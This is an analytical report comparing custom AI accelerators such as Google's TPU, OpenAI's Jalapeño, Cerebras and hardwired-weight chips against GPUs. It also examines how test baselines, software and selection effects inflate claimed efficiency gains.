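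The K80 is a weak guide to later GPUs because it had neither matrix units nor fast 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU's peak speed was 92 trillion operations a second, 33 times the K80's 2.8 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues note that an 8-bit integer multiplier can take up a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, which helps explain how the TPU could hold 65,536 multipliers.

Nvidia soon caught up on number formats. Its P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which cut the TPU's lead in peak speed from 33 times to 2. Per watt of rated power, the lead fell from about 66 times to 6.5. The V100 of 2017, which had matrix units unlike the P40, reached 125 trillion operations a second, more than the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues objected to a comparison with the P40 because Google couldn't have bought one in early 2015, and because nobody knew how much of its peak speed it would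 reach under Google's time limits. The P40 also used a 16-nanometre process and the TPU a 28-nanometre one. These are good reasons to think Google made the right decision, but they are less relevant to a developer who wants to know how a custom chip would compare with the GPUs on sale when it arrives.

The TPU's lead over the GPU depended heavily on the time limit for answers. For one network, the application's developers required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet this limit, the GPU had to process requests in batches of 16, which gave it 37 percent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU could use batches of 200. As a result, the TPU handled 16.7 times as many requests per second. With batches of 64, the GPU took 8.3 milliseconds and handled 2.7 times as many requests per second as it did with batches of 16. If the developers had accepted that small extra delay, the TPU's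 lead would have fallen to between 6 and 8 times.

The CPU was also held back by its software, which used floating-point arithmetic because writing efficient 8-bit code for it was a lot of work. Google's engineers wrote 8-bit code for one network and made it run about 3.5 times faster. If the other five had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

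Even after all this, the gain is still large. Google's first attempt, despite its slow memory, outperformed the hardware the company was using at the time by more than ten times. But much of that gain was available because GPU makers had not yet started designing for neural networks, and they have done so ever since.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn money by guessing numbers. A miner's computer puts a number through a fixed scrambling function called SHA-256 twice, checks whether the result is small enough, and tries another number if it isn't. Mining is extremely well suited to custom chips because each guess takes only a few thousand simple operations on a tiny amount of data and doesn't depend on any other guess.

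*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) gives speeds, prices and power use for several generations of mining equipment. A fast six-core CPU could make 33 million guesses a second, and the best GPU in the article was 20 times as fast. The table uses Taylor's figures to compare that GPU with later hardware.

| Hardware | Billion guesses per second | Watts per billion guesses per second | Billion guesses per second for $1,000 |
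|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 GPU | 0.675 | about 300 | 1.5 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | 45 | 0.8 |
| Butterfly Labs Jalapeno (65 nm) | 4.5 | 6.7 | 30 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 (16 nm) | 13,500 | 0.1 | 6,400 |

GPU software for Bitcoin mining appeared in September 2010, FPGA miners in June 2011 and the first custom chip in January 2013. The Jalapeno, an early custom machine, was about 44 times as energy-efficient as the GPU and 20 times as fast per dollar. Mining suits custom chips so well that the Jalapeno achieved this even though its chip was made with an older process than the GPU's and had a flawed design that used four to eight times as much power as its designers had expected.

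The Antminer S9 then improved on the Jalapeno's energy efficiency by almost 70 times. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that mining speed per square millimetre eventually reached about 600,000 times that of an old AMD CPU. Improvements after the first custom chip contributed a factor of nearly 600, so the move from the CPU to that chip accounts for the other factor of about 1,000. As their breakdown of transistor and design gains showed, nearly all of the later improvement came from better manufacturing rather than further specialisation. The one new algorithmic trick they mention, ASICBoost, added 20 percent.

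Even the manufacturing gain was partly a one-off. The first miners had little money and used processes that were already old, 130 and 110 nanometres. As mining became profitable, they moved from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months, much faster than the industry as a whole advanced. A company designing an AI chip today has to compete with GPUs made on some of the best processes available, so it can't get a similar gain from catching up.

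### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built the Anton supercomputers to simulate how proteins and other molecules move. A simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats the process. Simulating a thousandth of a second of motion takes hundreds of billions of these steps, and each can start only after the previous one finishes.

The first Anton started running in 2008 with 512 custom chips and a network designed for the messages the chips exchange at every simulation step. It allowed simulations about 100 times as long as earlier ones. In 2014 the laboratory reported that its second machine ran a standard 23,558-atom test 180 times as fast as any general-purpose computer.

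That figure is for the speed of one simulation. Adding processors to an ordinary supercomputer soon stops speeding up a simulation this small, because the processors spend most of each step waiting for messages from each other. A laboratory that wanted thousands of separate simulations could run one on each GPU and avoid most of the waiting, so Anton's advantage in total output was probably much smaller.

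Decoding is also sequential, since a language model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. Anton is therefore a good precedent for a machine that answers one user extremely quickly, but much weaker evidence that a data centre could produce 100 times as many tokens from the same power.

### How far language models resemble these cases

Language models have some of the features that made these gains possible. Most of their work is simple arithmetic that thousands of units can do in parallel, and numbers with few bits are accurate enough for much of it. They differ from the earlier workloads mainly in memory and in how often the work changes.

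A Bitcoin chip needs almost no memory, and builders of FPGA mining boards saved money by cutting it to a minimum. When 512 Anton chips simulate 23,558 atoms, each chip handles an average of 46. Dividing a language model with 70 billion weights among 512 chips would put 137 million weights on each. Faster arithmetic would not help a company whose chips are short of memory. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that companies running a model of this size may have to buy extra GPUs just to hold the weights and the users' conversations, even when their existing arithmetic units are mostly idle.

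Bitcoin's rules also fix the function that a mining chip has to calculate, and a video standard stays the same for years after publication. AI developers keep changing their models, which can make highly specialised chips obsolete, according to the survey. Google's engineers took this risk seriously in 2013 and made the TPU flexible enough to run networks that didn't exist yet. They credit its success partly to that flexibility. Matrix multiplication has remained central throughout, so a chip that speeds up only that operation is fairly unlikely to become obsolete, but GPUs already do matrix multiplication efficiently.

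Fuchs and Wentzlaff write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that fixed, highly parallel and well-understood work is the easiest to put on a custom chip, but that these same properties lead designers to the accelerator wall.

For language models, the jump from general hardware has largely happened already. GPUs replaced CPUs, and matrix units then appeared in both TPUs and GPUs. Another jump would need a similar change, such as removing the memory that holds the weights. A chip with hardwired weights does this and also fixes the calculation, so running a language model on it is more like Bitcoin mining than running one on any programmable chip. This similarity is the best reason to think a very large gain might still be possible, although the gain would apply to one model at a time.

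### How selection affects the evidence

These cases are famous because the gains were large. Hameed and colleagues said they chose video encoding partly because dedicated chips were known to have a 500-fold energy advantage there. Google's engineers remarked that tenfold differences between commercial products are rare in computer architecture. Averaging the gains from the TPU, Bitcoin chips and Anton would therefore overstate the typical gain from specialized hardware.

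Projects that never started are harder to see because they produced no performance figures. Google, for example, began discussing putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in its data centres in 2006. For years it decided against them, because the few suitable applications could run on spare CPUs at almost no cost.

Success with custom chips doesn't always last, either. In 1995, researchers began using 25 workstations fitted with a custom neural-network chip called T0. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the chip was 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the time at inference and 20 times as fast at training. The TPU's gain over a CPU was about the same. Yet in 2013 Google was still running its neural networks on CPUs and buying ordinary GPUs to train them.

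Researchers can also choose which workload to design for. Nine papers at a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016 proposed hardware for neural networks, and all nine dealt with convolutional networks. Such networks made up about 5 percent of Google's neural-network work and were among those on which the TPU did best. A reader of those papers would have learned little about LSTMs, for which the TPU's gain over the GPU was 8 times in one case and nothing in the other.

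Ceze, Hill and Wenisch (2016) wrote in *Arch2030*, a report on the future of computer architecture, that specialised hardware can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as software on a general-purpose chip. They cited the video-encoder study for this, but the gap in that study was 500 times, and the largest result it quoted from earlier work was about 1,000.

Ceze and colleagues also observed that specialised chips had so far succeeded commercially only in enormous markets, such as video games and mobile video, because few others could repay the cost of design. Language models now have such a market, so design cost is less of an obstacle for them than for most applications that never got a chip. But demand doesn't change how much memory a model needs or how well GPUs already run it. The TPU's results on LSTMs, between 1 and 8 times, are therefore probably a better starting point for estimating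 the gain from a programmable AI chip than results from Bitcoin mining. Even the TPU's results come from a comparison with a GPU that had no matrix units.

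## Custom accelerators tested against current GPUs

OpenAI has compared a chip built for running language models with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which have matrix units, unlike the GPUs that Google's first TPU was tested against. When both ran at their most productive settings, the custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same rated power. When both ran at the GPU's maximum speed per user, it produced 54 to 104 times as many. A GPU wastes nearly all of its capacity at that speed, so the second range supports the boldest claims about custom hardware less than it appears to.

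### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, a custom accelerator that is not limited to one model, with the semiconductor company Broadcom. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026), OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, describes it as programmable and not hard-coded for the company's own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, call it a general inference chip, and OpenAI's engineers showed them the video game Doom running on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design it for training, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for that.

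Jalapeño does its arithmetic much as a TPU does, with a grid of multipliers that hold the weights in place while other numbers pass through. Its memory design is the larger change. A GPU's cores share one memory system, so a request for data may cross much of the chip and wait behind other requests. OpenAI divided Jalapeño into 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Programmers put each part of the weights and the key-value cache beside the cores that will use it, so those cores can fetch most of their data over a short path without competing for it.

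The cores still have to exchange results. For example, when many slices each multiply part of a large table, the chip has to add up their partial sums before the next step can start. Jalapeño handles these exchanges, called collective operations, on a separate fast network that delivers numbers straight to the registers, the small storage slots next to the arithmetic units. A second, deliberately weak network carries everything else. A single network for both jobs would take more silicon and power, and urgent messages would sometimes wait behind ordinary ones.

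SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives an example of how much time GPUs can lose to waiting. Generating each token with the language model GLM-5 requires reading about 21 gigabytes of 4-bit weights. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can together read 64 terabytes a second, so this takes 0.33 milliseconds, and a single user could in principle get about 3,000 tokens a second. Yet the fastest results with conventional GPU software were 256 tokens a second for requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 181 for requests with 8,000. At the lower speed, each token takes 5.5 milliseconds on average. Much of the remaining time is spent starting and stopping thousands of small programs, known as kernels, and waiting for memory and for other GPUs. These delays are nearly the same whether a step produces one token for a single user or 100 tokens for 100 users, so the delay per token is greatest with a single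 user.

Jalapeño's local memory and collective network reduce the time its cores spend waiting for data and for each other. OpenAI also runs the decode loop as one large program that stays on the chip, which avoids most of the stopping and starting. The multiplier grids accept small blocks of numbers, so the chip does less padding when it is serving few users.

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Jalapeño handles both prefill and decode, and switches off the circuits that the current phase doesn't need. OpenAI decided against specialising further with a separate chip for each phase because the balance between the two keeps changing, and some chips would sit idle whenever it had too many of one kind. The key-value cache would also have to cross the network after every prefill.

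The main sacrifice, apart from training, is ease of programming. Each new family of models needs new low-level code, and some of OpenAI's kernels run to about 3,000 lines. The chip also relies on hardware that fetches data before a core requests it, which TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes as less predictable than letting software control the copying. OpenAI uses its own coding models to find programs that work well. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its experts' code. OpenAI will probably need to repeat some of this search for each new version of the chip, whereas code for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also runs on their successor.

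### The August 2026 test

*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) compares OpenAI's custom accelerator with two Nvidia GPUs from the Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the newer GB300. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures a system's total output at different speeds per user. It chose three models with public weights: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

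| Jalapeño against GPU | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in the comparison | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Highest throughput per kilowatt (tokens per second) | 85,448 against 44,960 (1.9 times) | 19,641 against 11,781 (1.7 times) | 18,195 against 11,862 (1.5 times) |
| Shortest time for a whole request (seconds) | 1.03 against 1.80 (1.7 times) | 1.65 against 5.99 (3.6 times) | 1.56 against 5.31 (3.4 times) |
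| Highest speed for one user (tokens per second) | 1,459 against 535 (2.7 times) | 700 against 169 (4.1 times) | 694 against 182 (3.8 times) |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the GPU's highest speed | 22,935 against 427 (54 times) | 12,258 against 118 (104 times) | 6,744 against 120 (56 times) |

The throughput figures count input and output tokens together, and about eight of every nine are input. Other companies count only output, which gives much smaller numbers for the same work. The largest gain in peak throughput, 1.9 times, was against the older GPU. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that OpenAI did not publish a GB300 result for GPT-OSS.

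OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in the company's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of school mathematics problems on Jalapeño as they do on Nvidia chips. Jalapeño is therefore unlikely to have gained its speed by producing worse answers.

### Why the lead ranges from 1.5 to 104 times

Every system in the test can trade total output for speed for each user by changing the batch size. In one GPU configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200.

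The 104-fold lead comes from the GB300 system's fastest setting, at which a DeepSeek R1 request of about 9,000 tokens took 5.99 seconds, or roughly 1,500 tokens a second. The system produced 118 tokens a second per kilowatt at that setting, which means it used almost 13 kilowatts. That is about the rated power of nine GPUs, so a whole server's worth of GPUs was probably serving a single user. At the same speed, Jalapeño served about eight users per kilowatt.

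Jalapeño's lead at 169 tokens a second per user is large mostly because the GB300 loses far more of its throughput at that speed. The GB300 kept only 1 percent of its peak throughput, while Jalapeño kept 62 percent. Multiplying that ratio by Jalapeño's 1.7-times lead at peak throughput gives a lead of about 104 times. Its leads on the other two models were smaller because it kept less of its peak throughput, 27 percent on GPT-OSS and 37 percent on Kimi K2.5, while the GPU again kept about 1 percent.

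Jalapeño's lead on a single model, Kimi K2.5, therefore ranged from 1.5 times in peak throughput to 56 times at 182 tokens a second per user. Shan and colleagues put it more than 9 times ahead of the next best chip at 100 tokens a second, on a measure that counts all the power a data centre has to supply. Above 182 tokens a second, the GB300 in OpenAI's test could not serve any users, so there is no finite ratio at those speeds.

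A buyer who wants the most work from a fixed power supply would run the GPUs at their most productive setting, so the relevant gain is 1.5 to 1.9 times. But the gain in speed still has value. At 169 tokens a second for each DeepSeek R1 user, the GPU's fastest speed, Jalapeño produced slightly more per kilowatt than the GB300 did at its own peak. An operator could therefore offer every user that speed without losing total output compared with a GPU fleet that answers slowly. On the two other models, the same choice would reduce output to between 51 and 57 percent of the GPU's peak, which is still a modest loss for so much speed.

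### What better GPU software does to the lead

OpenAI's main comparison left out multi-token prediction, a common way to speed up decode. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass. Each reading of the weights can therefore produce several tokens, up to eight in the version that ServeTheHome describes.

Neither chip used this method for the results in the table. OpenAI also compared Jalapeño without it against a GB300 with it, on DeepSeek R1. Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to about 1.5 times, and its lead in total request time from 3.6 to 2.2 times. The small change in peak throughput makes sense because a busy GPU has few idle arithmetic units for checking guesses.

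Multi-token prediction raises output far more at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative Decoding* reports that on a GB300 with 8-bit weights, at 60 tokens a second per user, it raised output from 3,004 to 8,373 tokens a second per GPU, or 2.8 times. At 84 tokens a second per user, output rose from 634 to 6,186, or 9.8 times. This gain came from software alone, and it was so large because the GPU was close to its speed limit without multi-token prediction.

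Nvidia has reached much higher single-user speeds than OpenAI's baseline. In NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries*, eight B200 GPUs ran DeepSeek R1 at 368 tokens a second for one user, up from 67 before a series of software improvements. That is more than twice the GB300's 169 in OpenAI's test. Nvidia's test used different requests, with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and it used multi-token prediction. Even so, using 368 as the baseline would reduce Jalapeño's lead in single-user speed from 4.1 times to about 1.9 times.

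Programmers can also remove some of the delays that Jalapeño's designers addressed in hardware. TileRT, a program for Nvidia GPUs, combines all the small decode kernels into one that stays on the chip. According to SemiAnalysis, eight B200s using TileRT ran GLM-5 at 340 tokens a second for one user on requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 1.9 times as fast as the best earlier GPU result. TileRT has drawbacks similar to those of chips specialised for speed. Each group of eight GPUs can serve only one request at a time, and TileRT's developers have to do a lot of work for each new kind of model.

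The 104-fold figure therefore comes from testing against a GPU without the software its owner would normally use for fast answers. Jalapeño would also benefit from that software, known as multi-token prediction, which OpenAI expects to make it another 3 to 5 times faster at the same efficiency. If so, its lead at high speeds would grow again, but nobody can calculate by how much from tests in which only the GPU used the method.

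### Power, packages and memory

OpenAI divided each system's output by the rated power of its chips, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño's sustained draw never exceeded 550 watts, or 79 percent of its rating. Using that figure instead would raise its output per watt by 27 percent. Its lead in peak throughput per watt would then be 1.9 to 2.4 times if the GPUs drew their full rated power, but OpenAI did not publish measured power for them. The lead would be the same as the one based on rated power if the GPUs also drew 79 percent of their rating, and smaller if they drew less.

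OpenAI's choice is reasonable because operators usually have to reserve enough electricity for the rated power. They can sometimes fit more chips into the same supply by managing power closely, but this works for GPUs too. Nvidia claims in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that its power-management software allows up to 40 percent more GPUs per megawatt. Correcting for actual power use could therefore favour either custom chips or GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against comparing measured energy with the total power a facility reserves, because the total includes overhead such as cooling.

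The chip's own efficiency also matters less because other equipment in the system draws power. Shan and colleagues report that a 128-chip Jalapeño system draws about 160 kilowatts, including its host processors and network switches. The chips' ratings add up to 90 kilowatts, so the system needs about 1.8 watts for every watt of rated chip power. GPU systems have similar overheads, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every speed when Shan and colleagues counted all the power a data centre must supply.

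The GB300 beats Jalapeño when they are compared by package, the unit that a buyer would call one chip. TechRadar puts the GB300's throughput per package 20 to 25 percent higher, and OpenAI's figures work out at 20 percent on DeepSeek R1 and 30 percent on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño was 11 percent ahead of the older GB200. But a Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon and Jalapeño's has one, so per unit area of processor silicon, Jalapeño led by roughly the same factor as it did per kilowatt. A developer short of wafers would therefore gain about as much from Jalapeño as one short of electricity, if it could get wafers for Jalapeño's newer manufacturing process.

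Specialisation may not explain the whole gain, because Jalapeño also uses that newer process and HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the GB300's. Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin, has both, so it can be used to estimate how much they contribute. The table uses published specifications, with Rubin's taken from its 1,800-watt version.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (watts) | 1,400 | 1,800 | 700 |
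| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 15,000 | 35,000 | 13,400 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 22.4 | 15.4 |
| Operations per second per watt (trillions) | 10.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt (terabytes per second) | 5.7 | 12.4 | 22 |

Jalapeño can do 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB300, which is close to its lead in peak throughput. Rubin, a GPU that can also train models, can do just as much arithmetic per watt as Jalapeño. Little of the 1.5 to 1.7 times gain over the GB300 therefore seems to have come from giving up flexibility. OpenAI's AI-designed circuits helped modestly, for example by reducing the area of the matrix units by 10 percent.

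Jalapeño's specialisation shows more clearly in its memory bandwidth, which per watt is 3.9 times the GB300's and 1.8 times Rubin's. Its designers devoted more of the power budget to moving data and less to arithmetic, and they concentrated on 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, its peak speed is 3,400 trillion operations a second, a quarter of its 4-bit peak. Such a chip suits low-precision inference but would be a poor choice for training, which often needs higher precision.

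### Vera Rubin as the baseline

Shan and colleagues consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair for the same reason. Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin, a system of Rubin GPUs and Vera processors, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Most of the custom chips will arrive in 2027, so a buyer without them could buy Rubin instead.

The summary of *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, published by SemiAnalysis (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), puts Vera Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times the GB200's, a figure that has been widely repeated. In the detailed comparison, however, 5.4 times is the gain over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 at 300 tokens a second per user, a speed the GB200 cannot reach. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball attribute the large ratio to the GB300 being at the last, barely usable point of its range. Rubin produced only about twice as much as the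 GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about 4 times as much at around 200.

The Rubin measurements came from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia hardware, and SemiAnalysis compared them with its own Blackwell data. CoreWeave's headline was a tenfold gain over the GB200, measured at about 150 tokens a second per user against a GB200 running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues think a baseline with old software is fair for comparing two products early in their lives. For a company buying hardware in 2026, the updated GB200 or GB300 is the better baseline.

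Nvidia has since claimed up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on recorded sessions of AI coding agents running the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro model. It published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. This comparison is between GPUs, so a new general-purpose chip can evidently outperform its predecessor by a factor of 10 or 30 in the same way that a custom chip can, if the test includes speeds or conversation lengths that the older hardware handles badly.

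The comparison between Jalapeño and Rubin is less certain. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. The other results suggest the two are closer to a tie when total output matters most. Rubin produces about twice as much as the GB300 at low speeds, while Jalapeño's peak was only about 1.5 times that of a GB300 with multi-token prediction. Dividing these ratios would put Rubin a third ahead, but this is only a rough check because the comparisons count tokens and power differently.

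Jalapeño's advantage at high speeds is easier to believe, because it reached 700 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek R1 without multi-token prediction, while the fastest Rubin result that Ibarra and colleagues quote is 350. Both systems were new and improving quickly. OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds in under two weeks, and expects about 25 percent more performance per watt from a second version of the chip that was already in production.

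More realistic requests could move the comparison in either direction. In AgentX, SemiAnalysis's newer test with recorded coding sessions, the median input has about 140,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in OpenAI's test. Long conversations require reading a lot of data from the key-value cache, which should suit a chip with so much memory bandwidth per watt. But they also depend on software that stores and retrieves old parts of a conversation and sends each request to the right chip. OpenAI's August test hardly used such software. It also left out the largest open models of the time, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, for which Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results.

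### Google's and Amazon's chips, and training

Google and Amazon have had custom chips in service for much longer than OpenAI. Patel and Singh date Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, to November 2025 and the first deliveries of Amazon's Trainium3 to December 2025. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño was ahead of every Google chip they had been able to test, but SemiAnalysis was still expecting results for Ironwood in August 2026.

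Shan and colleagues suggest why these older designs might do worse at high speeds. TPUs and Trainium chips have very large multiplier grids, and parts of the grid sit idle when a model's tables don't divide neatly into blocks of that size or when batches are small. Jalapeño's smaller blocks fit language models better and avoid some of this waste. The chip also moved to HBM4 before Google's and Amazon's established chips did, but both companies can buy that memory too.

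Large gains are harder to find in training, because each weight the chip reads serves many tokens and the fixed delays matter less. The specifications of Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, are consistent with this. The chip can do 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations a second and read 6.5 terabytes a second from memory, or about 1,900 operations per byte. Jalapeño's ratio is 870, but Nvidia's GB300 has almost the same ratio as the TPU 8t, even though Google was free to choose a different balance between arithmetic and memory.

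These are vendor specifications, and calculating an efficiency gain would also require the TPU's power use. They do suggest that a training chip has fewer obvious things to remove than an inference chip. Karfakis and colleagues' simulated designs also suggest this, as they were only 1.17 to 1.47 times as fast as an A100 on training. Patel and Singh still regard GPUs as the main chips for training, and think custom chips do best on stable work in very large volumes.

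They also report that GPUs account for about 80 percent of revenue from AI accelerators. If a TPU or Trainium chip could do ten times as much training for the same money, it would be strange for so many buyers to keep choosing GPUs. Chip sales may undercount Google's and Amazon's chips, since the companies use many of them internally or rent them out. Familiarity with Nvidia's software and limited factory capacity could also keep buyers with Nvidia for a while. Still, a tenfold difference would be hard to miss in such a large market, though a difference of 1.5 or 2 times could easily go unnoticed.

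### Chips that keep the weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq have gone further than OpenAI by storing weights in fast memory on the processor. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire wafer. Its CS-3 system has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory that can deliver 21,000 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis. That is about 330 times the memory bandwidth of a server with eight B200s.

The gain in speed is much smaller. In the demonstration described earlier, Cerebras hardware ran a model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, they take up 140 gigabytes, and eight B200s could read them at most 457 times a second. Without multi-token prediction, that limits the GPUs to 457 tokens a second for one user, so Cerebras would be at least 3.3 times as fast. SemiAnalysis similarly concludes that no eight-GPU server can match Cerebras on a model of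 this kind, however good the server's software is.

However, the conclusion depends on the number format. With 4-bit weights, the GPUs' theoretical limit would rise to about 1,800 tokens a second, more than Cerebras achieved in that demonstration. GPUs rarely get near their theoretical limit with one user, so Cerebras would probably still be faster in practice. But with more than 300 times the bandwidth, it would be only a few times faster, because other delays limit the speed once reading the weights is no longer the slowest step.

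Cerebras also gives up memory capacity for speed. The weights of Kimi K2.5 take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they would fill almost 12 Cerebras processors, each a whole wafer, without counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Three Jalapeño chips could hold the same weights, and a manufacturer can cut dozens of chips of that size from one wafer. For very large models, then, the fastest specialised hardware may produce less total work from a fixed supply of wafers than GPUs would, unless it can serve a very large number of users at once.

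Groq takes a similar approach, with a compiler that plans every movement of data before the program runs. Its chips were meant to beat Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia has since acquired Groq's chip team and is adding the Groq 3 LPX to the Vera Rubin platform, according to Exxact's *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Recap*. Rubin GPUs supply the large memory and high throughput, and the Groq chips supply speed. Buyers of general-purpose hardware will then be able to add some specialised hardware from the same supplier, so any new custom chip will have a stronger baseline to beat.

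The start-up Etched has narrowed its design in another way, by building chips only for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. According to Shan and colleagues, its chips have very large multiplier grids, like TPUs, and may need large batches to use them well. This would suit a company that wants the greatest total output and has plenty of requests. But when batches are large, GPU matrix units already spend most of their energy on useful arithmetic, so there is little room to improve on this. Etched's gains would have to come mainly from fitting more multipliers into the same silicon or using less energy to move data.

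SemiAnalysis raises an objection to all such machines. A company with GPUs can move them between fast and slow service within hours by changing the software, but one that buys separate hardware for fast answers has to guess how many users will want them. A wrong guess leaves expensive machines idle or forces the company to turn customers away. Jalapeño largely avoids this problem because one chip does both jobs well, which may be worth more to OpenAI than a higher peak speed.

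### The gains side by side

The table also includes GPU comparisons, because software and new GPU generations produced ratios of the same size as custom chips. "Vendor" marks figures from companies that make or rent out the hardware.

| Hardware | Baseline | Metric | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | GB200 or GB300, neither side with multi-token prediction | Peak tokens per second per rated kilowatt | 1.5 to 1.9 times | OpenAI, vendor |
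| Jalapeño | Same | Time for a whole request | 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter | OpenAI, vendor |
| Jalapeño | Same, at the GPU's highest speed | Tokens per second per rated kilowatt | 54 to 104 times | OpenAI, vendor |
| Jalapeño | GB300 with multi-token prediction | Peak tokens per second per rated kilowatt | About 1.5 times | ServeTheHome, from vendor |
| Jalapeño | GB300, neither side with multi-token prediction | Peak tokens per second per package | 0.77 to 0.83 times | Calculated from OpenAI, vendor |
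| Vera Rubin | GB300 with July 2026 software | Output tokens per second per megawatt | About 2 times at up to 100 tokens a second per user, 5.4 times at 300 | Ibarra and colleagues, partly from vendor |
| Vera Rubin | GB200 with 2025 software | Output tokens per second per megawatt | Up to 10 times | CoreWeave, vendor |
| Vera Rubin | GB300 on coding-agent sessions | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 30 times | NVIDIA, vendor |
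| GB300 with multi-token prediction | The same GPU without it | Tokens per second per GPU | 2.8 times at 60 tokens a second per user, 9.8 times at 84 | SemiAnalysis |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | Best earlier GPU result on GLM-5 | Speed for one user | 1.9 times | SemiAnalysis |
| Cerebras | Theoretical limit of eight B200s with 16-bit weights | Speed for one user | About 3.3 times | Calculated from a vendor demonstration and SemiAnalysis |

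## Chips with one model built in

A programmable chip always has to read the model's weights from memory. Building the weights into the chip avoids this, but the chip can then run only that model. The boldest claims about custom AI hardware concern two such designs. HC1 is a working chip from the start-up Taalas, and HNLPU is a design that researchers in China have simulated but not manufactured. HNLPU's designers report that it is more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. But the H100 in their comparison produced only 45 tokens a second, and a busy H100 can process thousands. Compared with a busy H100, HNLPU would be roughly 5 to 13 times as energy-efficient.

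### How weights become part of a chip

To calculate one output number in a layer of a language model, a chip multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. A GPU uses the same arithmetic units for every layer, so it has to keep fetching new weights. A hardwired chip has a fixed place for every weight in the model, so only the input numbers move from one layer to the next.

One way to build a weight into a chip is to store it in read-only memory, or ROM, a grid of wires in which each crossing stores one bit. The factory makes a connection at a crossing to store a 1 and leaves it out to store a 0. ROM needs at most one transistor per bit, while SRAM, the rewritable memory on most processors, usually needs six, so designers can fit far more weights close to the arithmetic circuits. The chip still has to read the ROM, but each bit travels a very short distance, and the chip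 can read all parts of the ROM at the same time. It no longer has to read the weights from HBM, the step that limits a GPU's speed when it serves one user.

Designers can also build each weight into the circuit that multiplies by it, so the weights need no separate memory. A circuit that only ever multiplies by 3 can be much simpler than one that has to multiply by any number. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the HNLPU, estimates that multiplying by a fixed 4-bit weight takes 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a general 4-bit multiplier.

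A hardwired chip still needs some ordinary memory for the key-value cache, which for Llama 3 8B takes up 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens. The HNLPU design uses 136 square millimetres for 320 megabytes of such memory. At that density, the cache for a single 4,000-token conversation would take up more than a quarter of a very large chip, and a 128,000-token conversation would need far more memory than fits. An operator can therefore adjust the context length of a hardwired chip, but only within the limits of its memory.

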